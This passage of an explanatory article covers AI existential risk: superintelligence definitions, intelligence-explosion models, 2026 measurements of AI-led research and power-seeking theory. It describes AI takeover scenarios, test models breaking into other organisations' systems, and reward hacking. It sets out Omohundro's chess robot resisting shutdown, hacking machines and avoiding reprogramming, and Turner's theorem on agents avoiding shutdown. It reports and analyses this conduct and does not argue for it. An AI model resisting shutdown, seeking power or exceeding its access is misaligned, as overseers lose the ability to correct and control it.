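# Could AI disempower humanity? The dispute over superintelligence and existential risk, and how Europe, the UK and the US regulate it

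## What superintelligence, existential risk and disempowerment mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction or leaves humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. Mathematicians raised the idea in the 1950s, philosophers turned it into a formal argument half a century later, and company executives and governments have disputed it in public since 2023. Some of the people who build the most capable systems think the danger is real and close. Other experts think it is remote, or that talking about it distracts from the harm AI already does. Much of the dispute is substantive, but some of it arises because people use "superintelligence", "extinction" and "loss of control" as if they meant the same thing.

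### The machines

An *AI agent* is a program that can carry out tasks without constant human supervision, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. An agent can run code or use other software to pursue a goal that someone has set, whereas a system that only answers questions needs a person to act on its answers.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, have in mind systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform, a standard based as much on economic usefulness as on intellect. Rendall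 and colleagues note that many researchers expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived. They probably disagree partly because they define AGI differently.

*Superintelligence* goes further and means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain that matters, including scientific creativity, strategy and social skill. A chess program that beats every living player is far from superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Newspapers often use the word more loosely, for any AI that surpasses human intelligence at all.

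*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. The mathematician Wiener (1960) described the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, long before it had that name. He wrote that an automated bottle factory set for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is neither hostile nor especially clever, but it ruins its owner because it pursues the wrong goal faster than the owner can notice.

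### The outcomes

The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the standard definition of an *existential risk* as one that, if it happened, would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

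Whether the harm is permanent matters a great deal in this scheme. Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that an endurable event need not be acceptable. Extinction is the most obvious terminal outcome, but not the only one. He uses the term "crunches" for futures in which human life continues but its potential is permanently thwarted.

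Bostrom also ties risk to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people did not yet know this. By the same reasoning, if AI sceptics turn out to be right in 2060, that will not show that the worry was unreasonable in 2026.

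Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion not completely clear, and asks, among other things, whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value. Bostrom's definition also refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which arguably includes a civilisation of machines, so human extinction might not meet the definition if such a civilisation survived. Most people who worry about AI would still call that outcome a catastrophe, so the usual reading centres on humanity's survival and potential.

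*Disempowerment* is humanity's permanent loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. *Takeover* is the violent or stealthy version, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. Amadori and colleagues surveyed expert statements and found theories ranging from a single system that cooperates until it is ready to strike, to a gradual handover in which AI replaces people in one economic, political and social role after another. Regulators and evaluators tend to prefer the term *loss of control*, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's effective control. This term also covers brief incidents that disempower nobody, such as when an agent escapes a test environment and engineers shut it down the next day.

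### Two fears and four cases

Fear of superintelligence is about one possible cause of existential catastrophe, machines that surpass humans and end their dominance, while fear of existential risk is about the catastrophe itself, whatever its cause. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, voiced a fear of being surpassed that didn't involve catastrophe. He remarked in 1951 that even if people kept thinking machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, rightly quotes the line as an early warning, though the harm it warns of is a blow to humanity's standing.

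Crossing the cause with the outcome gives four cases.

| | Existential catastrophe | No existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A hostile takeover | Humans outclassed but flourishing |
| No superintelligence | An engineered pandemic | A biased hiring tool |

In 2002, Bostrom illustrated the top-left case with a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and obeys by converting the whole solar system, including the person who asked, into a giant calculating device. He also offered, as a basis for discussion, a rough ranking of ways intelligent life could suddenly end. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, below nuclear war and just above an engineered virus. Several of the entries don't require AI, including asteroids, which ranked lower.

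Even then, the engineered virus was more plausible than the calculating device. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half the vaccinated ones. AI well short of superintelligence could make such work easier for someone who meant harm. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked attempts to use them for research that could have led to biological weapons. Most pandemics would still fall outside the left-hand column, because they would neither kill everybody nor leave civilisation unable to recover.

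The statistician I. J. Good gave an early account of how superintelligence might not lead to catastrophe. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) expected machines to design better machines until human work became unnecessary, and thought the result might be utopia or extermination depending on how the machines handled it. He wrote that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. The bottom-right case is the most familiar. A hiring tool that marks down women or members of a minority harms applicants, but nobody thinks it will cause human extinction.

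The camps in the dispute mostly argue about different cells. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine", the view that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and end up extinct or permanently disempowered. Holders of the "dominance doctrine" also expect superintelligence but assume its operators can control it, so they worry about which country gets there first. If the winner imposed an order that nobody could ever overturn, that too might count as existential under Bostrom's definition. Holders of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much of the work people do without upending civilisation, and they worry about unemployment, concentrated wealth and manipulation. These worries belong in the bottom-right cell, as do most of the arguments made by critics of biased and fraudulent uses of AI. Specialists in biological weapons work on the bottom-left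 cell, as do people who fear that rivalry over AI could start a nuclear war, a danger that Rendall and colleagues treat separately from loss of control.

An argument that holds for one cell may be irrelevant to another. If a sceptic proved that superintelligence is a century away, the risks in the top row would not apply for now, but the engineered virus would be as dangerous as before. Proof that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 would not establish whether it will kill anyone.

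### From Turing to September 2026

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) assumed that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences of building them. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not mention extinction or explain why the machines would want control; he seems to have thought that superior ability would bring it. He spent more words on intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do keeping up with the machines.

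Wiener supplied part of what Turing left out. Draughts-playing programs of the day could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of training, and Wiener took this as proof that a learning machine can escape its maker's effective control. He also warned that machines might act so fast that people would understand what they were doing too late to stop them. He compared a machine's owner to a Roman whose clever Greek slave ends up running the household, and wrote, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His most alarming example, which doesn't require superintelligence, is a machine trained on war games to fight a push-button war. If the rules for scoring the games failed to capture what its country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

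Good returned to the subject in 1965 with the "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the passage, which Gizmodo reproduces, he described the first such machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often drop. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine.

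For decades only a few scientists considered these ideas, until Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made them a subject of wide debate. He compared people to horses, which ploughs and carriages first made more productive and tractors and cars then replaced. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. The comparison is an odd fit for a book about hostile takeover, because horses lost their place by ceasing to be useful rather than through an uprising against them. In remarks that appear in Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom said that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely.

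On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single-sentence appeal to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Veiga puts the number of signatories at more than 350. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so people with quite different worries could sign it, but it also gave little guidance on what to do. Critics suspected public relations or an attempt by large companies to shape regulation in their favour, and some wanted attention on known harms instead. Dan Hendrycks, the center's head, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. In October 2025 an open letter called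 for a specific measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe, and strong public support.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The dispute flared again on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making that decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science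 at Anthropic, publicly agreed, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above one in ten, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Four days after the resignation, on a Saturday, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the essay appeared at 10 in the morning, Elon Musk agreed with it an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it at 7 in the evening but said the details needed working through. Amodei's most striking warning was that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The damage he mentioned, according to The Times of Israel, was hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be an enormous loss of control but an endurable one on Bostrom's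 scale, although much of the coverage treated the warning as a prediction of doom.

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, and President Trump both replied quickly. Sacks argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen". Amodei had already conceded part of the point about adversaries, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's.

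### The chain

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous has largely kept the form Bostrom gave it in 2014. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out its premises and conclusion. A superintelligence could take control of any resource on Earth, including people. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power, which is the thesis of instrumental convergence. The conclusion is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

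The argument is a chain of four steps: AI becomes far more capable than humans, it seeks power, it succeeds, and the result is a catastrophe.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the conclusion is only as likely as all of them happening together. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the conclusion about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50% a step, the figure is about 6%. Two people who disagree modestly about every step can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion, and a sceptic needs to find only one step unlikely. Turing argued from machines' capability to their taking control without explaining what would motivate them. Wiener offered a motive of sorts in the badly chosen purpose, and Good's utopia follows if the machines' aims are right.

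If one step fails, that removes only the danger that depends on it. Someone can still release an engineered virus without any machine seeking power, and people can gradually hand over their economy and institutions to AI systems that never tried to take them.

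## Whether AI could become far more capable than humans

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that if humans build something more intelligent than themselves, they may end up in the position gorillas are in now. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but humans came to dominate other species through intelligence, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what people decide to do about forests and poaching.

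A gap in intelligence can decide which species controls the other, although a lone human in a forest doesn't dominate a gorilla. Humans gained power over gorillas by cooperating in large numbers and passing on tools and knowledge over thousands of generations. AI systems may not need that long, since they learn from what people have already written down and, as Rendall and colleagues point out, could copy themselves until they far outnumbered humans. But people can design AI and take precautions against it, a chance gorillas never had with humans. These arguments matter only if AI becomes far more intelligent than humans.

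The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, expects a wide gap between AI and human abilities to open quickly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues this largely from hardware. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could grow, because a wider one would have made walking upright harder, but engineers can build a bigger AI system by connecting more chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI also cites the board game Go. Within a year, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

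The hardware figures make it hard to believe that human ability is a natural maximum. But they don't show how to turn fast hardware into good judgement, which a pocket calculator lacks despite its fast transistors. Go is an unusually favourable case because it has fixed rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as the computer can play. MIRI itself expects weaker systems to have a mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, which describes the models of 2026 fairly well.

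### The intelligence explosion

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) describes how Good's intelligence explosion might unfold. It starts when AI takes over parts of AI research, such as writing code or running experiments, which helps developers finish a better system sooner. That system does more of the work on its successor, and does it better, so the successor arrives sooner still. Researchers call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. Ord uses the term whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it, and he doesn't assume that the gains will accelerate.

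They snowball only if each improvement takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last. The second takes 8.4 months, the third just under six, and the tenth about two weeks. Endless doublings then fit into 40 months:

12 + (12 × 0.7) + (12 × 0.7²) + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40

If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, capability still grows, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time.

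| Capability compared with the start | Months needed, ratio 0.7 | Months needed, ratio 1 | Months needed, ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 32 times | 33 | 60 | 89 |
| 1,024 times | 39 | 120 | 312 |
| About a million times | 40 | 240 | 2,240 |

Taken literally, the 0.7 column leads to infinite capability in month 40, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Something would break the pattern first. But if it broke after only ten doublings, capability would have grown a thousandfold in a little over three years, with the last five doublings taking less than six months in total.

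In 1985, when computing speeds were doubling at regular intervals, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AIs running on those computers took over the work of speeding them up. Each doubling would also double the AIs' working speed, halving the time to the next doubling. If the first took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and the whole series, however long, would fit into four years.

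### What sets the ratio

Solomonoff's example ignores that research slows down because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts and because the easiest ideas get used up first. Ord discusses a model, adapted from work by the economist Charles Jones, that gives each effect a number. In this model, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their progress by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

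Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. If the amount of computing power stays fixed, then

growth of A per year ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

The percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ − β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. For each doubling to take 0.7 times as long as the last, λ must exceed β by about 0.5. If each takes 1.2 times as long, β exceeds λ by about 0.26. Solomonoff's ratio of 0.5 is the extreme case in which researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. A small error in estimating λ or β can change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown, and Ord warns that existing measurements are too rough to settle a close case.

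He also thinks the model omits an important factor, the time each trip round the loop takes, which he calls the *generation time*. Developers can improve the software around a model in seconds, but improving its pretraining, the first stage of training, takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. Suppose each generation doubles capability but takes at least three months. Growth in the 0.7 example then stops accelerating after the fourth doubling. By month 40, capability has grown 128-fold, and it keeps doubling every three months.

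Ord finds a path like this plausible, with progress speeding up greatly and eventually levelling off as it meets limits in hardware, training data or system design. He doesn't regard it as safe. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, developers would still make a decade's progress every year.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent thought the argument was 41–60% likely to be broadly correct, as in earlier surveys going back to 2016.

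### How much AI research AI already does

In 2025 sceptics could reply that the loop of self-improvement had not started. In July the American think tank Brookings published *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), which judged AI firms "not very close" to a system that could threaten people. It saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were near to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician, and thought that ever-larger training runs had stopped producing progress. In November El Louadi (2025) added in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no system had sustained its own improvement. He the paper reported that gains in experiments were modest and levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people had devised every major advance in model design.

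The technician claim was out of date by the end of summer 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records, one instance of Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and another rated the degree of automation. Using Claude to assess its own work is an obvious weakness, and the percentage doesn't show whether Claude leads the most important parts of the research. Even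 heavily discounted, the results are well beyond what Brookings thought was in sight.

Outside measurements also contradict the idea that AI progress has hit a wall. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their *time horizon*, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined as how long humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves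 could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The trend therefore looks reliable, even though the 27-hour estimate is imprecise.

A faster trend doesn't prove that AI is causing it. To investigate the cause, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. Their main estimate, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on an index that combines many tests have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI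 accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

These findings count against El Louadi's claim that the record showed no acceleration. Even in 2025, his evidence was weaker than it looked, because the smooth line in his main chart shows predicted rather than measured improvement. He calculated it from the growth in computing power with a standard formula, which would give a smooth line whether or not AI was speeding up research.

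But his narrower claim still holds, because nobody has shown an AI system improving itself repeatedly without people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

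### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI may help with research but doubts that the gains could compound for long. Rendall and colleagues think his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) may be one of the two strongest pieces against the idea. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow stage can hold up everything else, and that computing would eventually reach physical limits.

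Computer chips are the usual example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips still improved at a fairly steady rate because the industry kept adding researchers. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the additional researchers. The history of chips therefore shows that β is well above zero, but it doesn't show that β is larger than λ.

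El Louadi offers a more direct measure. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

He argues more broadly that developers buy progress with hardware, which would make it an ordinary product of money and human effort. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disagrees. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to his colleague Sam McCandlish, cited in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026,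 including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had tended to assume. METR is also confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute.

This matters because software can improve much faster than anyone can build chip factories. But hardware still limits progress, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need computing power. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If half of a research cycle is spent waiting for experiments to finish, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace.

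Something similar is already happening with code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if the code is as good as before. Kwa's estimate is lower than eightfold because coding is only part of the job, and others at METR dispute even the lower figure.

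It is hard to tell from outside whether such bottlenecks will soon slow progress. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One year at double speed is also consistent with two different futures. The ratio may be below 1, in which case the pace will keep rising. Or Anthropic may have had a one-off gain as its staff learned to use AI agents, after which progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating further. As Ord shows, growth over a limited period isn't enough to tell an explosion from a faster but steady climb. Thorstad's objection remains unresolved, although acceleration in 2026 is what one would expect if he were wrong.

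### Tasks without a checkable answer

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt many problems and reward it for success. This method works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. In 2025, Brookings similarly described the latest gains as limited to fields with clear answers, a claim that has held up better than the rest of its argument.

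METR's newer tests include tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on work that is hard to score, so progress on such tasks may be delayed rather than blocked.

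Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work is evidence against the steeper forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares this data with time horizons extrapolated from general test scores. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This casts more doubt on the extrapolations than on METR's own measurements, but it is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as 27 hours of an ordinary job.

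The loop needs judgement because someone has to choose which experiments are worth running. If AI handles everything except that choice, the loop can go only as fast as people can choose. Ord also suggests that AI could become enormously efficient without ever excelling at tasks that lack a clear measure of success. Such an AI might be far better than any human at mathematics and programming but mediocre at strategy or persuasion, and so would not be superintelligent as most people in the dispute define it.

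### Slow adoption

Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world at roughly the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Rendall and colleagues report a similar objection, that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they affect the economy.

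The measurements of 2026 provide little evidence for or against this argument, because they come from software tasks and AI companies rather than hospitals or building sites. AI companies have strong reasons to adopt their own products quickly, whereas a hospital may well take years to reorganise around a model that can already do much of its paperwork.

However, slow adoption is a better argument against sudden economic change than against superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement requires only a handful of laboratories to adopt AI, and those laboratories develop the AI they use. Kaplan's charts include three models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released when 机器之心 reported on them in early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model available to the public. Anthropic can use such a model to help develop its successor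 before any customer adopts it.

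## Whether capable AI systems would seek power

An AI far more capable than any person would threaten human control only if it used its abilities to gain power, or if someone used it to do so. The usual explanation of why an AI might seek power starts from the observation that power is useful for almost any purpose, and doesn't involve malice, ambition or fear of death.

### Why a chess robot might resist shutdown

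The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switched it off, it would play no more chess, so a robot that can foresee this has a reason to prevent it. Extra computing power would improve its play, which gives it a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. It also has a reason to resist being reprogrammed to play draughts, because it would then play less chess.

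Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return helps people with very different aims stay out of trouble, but they don't have a drive to do it.

Bostrom split the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and still aim only to calculate the digits of pi. Even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system that plans brilliantly might not understand them.

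The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build. Bostrom accepts that developers might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he thinks it would probably be easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

Bostrom sets out the thesis of *instrumental convergence* by listing five means that would serve most final goals: survival, keeping those goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He attaches exceptions to most of them. Software that can duplicate itself need not protect any particular copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises, and one surrounded by equally powerful rivals may find that expansion isn't worth it. But even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources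 to check and recheck the count, as long as checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

Together, the two theses imply that even great intelligence would not guarantee that a machine was wise or kind. They don't show that its goals would be bad, because that depends on where the goals come from.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some behaviours and not others, rather than writing a goal into the code. This training can go wrong in two ways.

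*Reward misspecification* occurs when developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes. Its developers rewarded it for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, so it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the tomatoes.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. One agent learned to open chests with keys, so collecting keys had always helped it. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

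These were simple systems, and neither sought power. But an agent that could plan far ahead would have Omohundro's reasons to protect whatever goal it had ended up with, including a mistaken one. Developers can retrain an agent that hoards keys, but they might have more trouble if it understood that retraining would leave it with fewer keys.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Critics have suspected that the idea of power-seeking AI merely projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

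Their setting is a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent making a series of choices. In each of a finite set of states, the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function R gives every state a number. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the largest possible discounted total reward, and V*(s, γ) is that total when the agent starts from state s.

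Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E stands for the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects the reward for its current state whatever it does next. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ converts the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1, into something like an average reward per step.

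Suppose that every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so it receives the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, which is the state's power. If the agent can instead choose between staying and moving permanently to one other state, it gets the higher of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. The state with more options has more power, even though nobody has specified the agent's goal.

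The main results show that when an agent chooses between two actions, the one that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions if two conditions hold. The first is that this action leads to a region containing a copy of everything the other action offers, with the states relabelled, plus something extra. The second is that the agent has no other route to the region that either action leads to.

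"Most" here means that if any reward function's rewards are reshuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. The proof pairs these functions by swapping the rewards of matching states, which turns any function that favours the smaller region into one that favours the larger.

Exact copies of this kind are rare. Turner and colleagues prove a version that applies more widely for a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average reward. This version compares only the places where the agent could end up. Suppose such an agent can reach ten end states, including shutdown, and stay in whichever it chooses. If the ten rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so the agent prefers shutdown one time in ten. With a thousand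 end states, it would prefer shutdown one time in a thousand.

The power formula gives the same result. Before the agent commits itself, its power is the average value of the highest of ten random numbers, which is 10/11, or about 0.91. Once it has shut down, its power is 0.5.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of final configurations within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. The calculation doesn't assume a survival instinct, so the objection that it projects human ambition onto AI doesn't apply.

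The result applies only to optimal behaviour, though, and Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They also only conjecture that such behaviour would extend from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense, which is the step that matters most to everyone else.

Later work considers systems more like real ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 paper in which Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that an agent whose learned goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't optimise reward. Developers use reward to shape a system, but the trained system may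 pursue something else or have no definite goal. If that is right, an optimal agent with a random reward function may be a poor stand-in for a trained model.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad, whose doubts about the intelligence explosion came up earlier, thinks that arguments from power-seeking, including Joe Carlsmith's well-known six-step version, run together three claims:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
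- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

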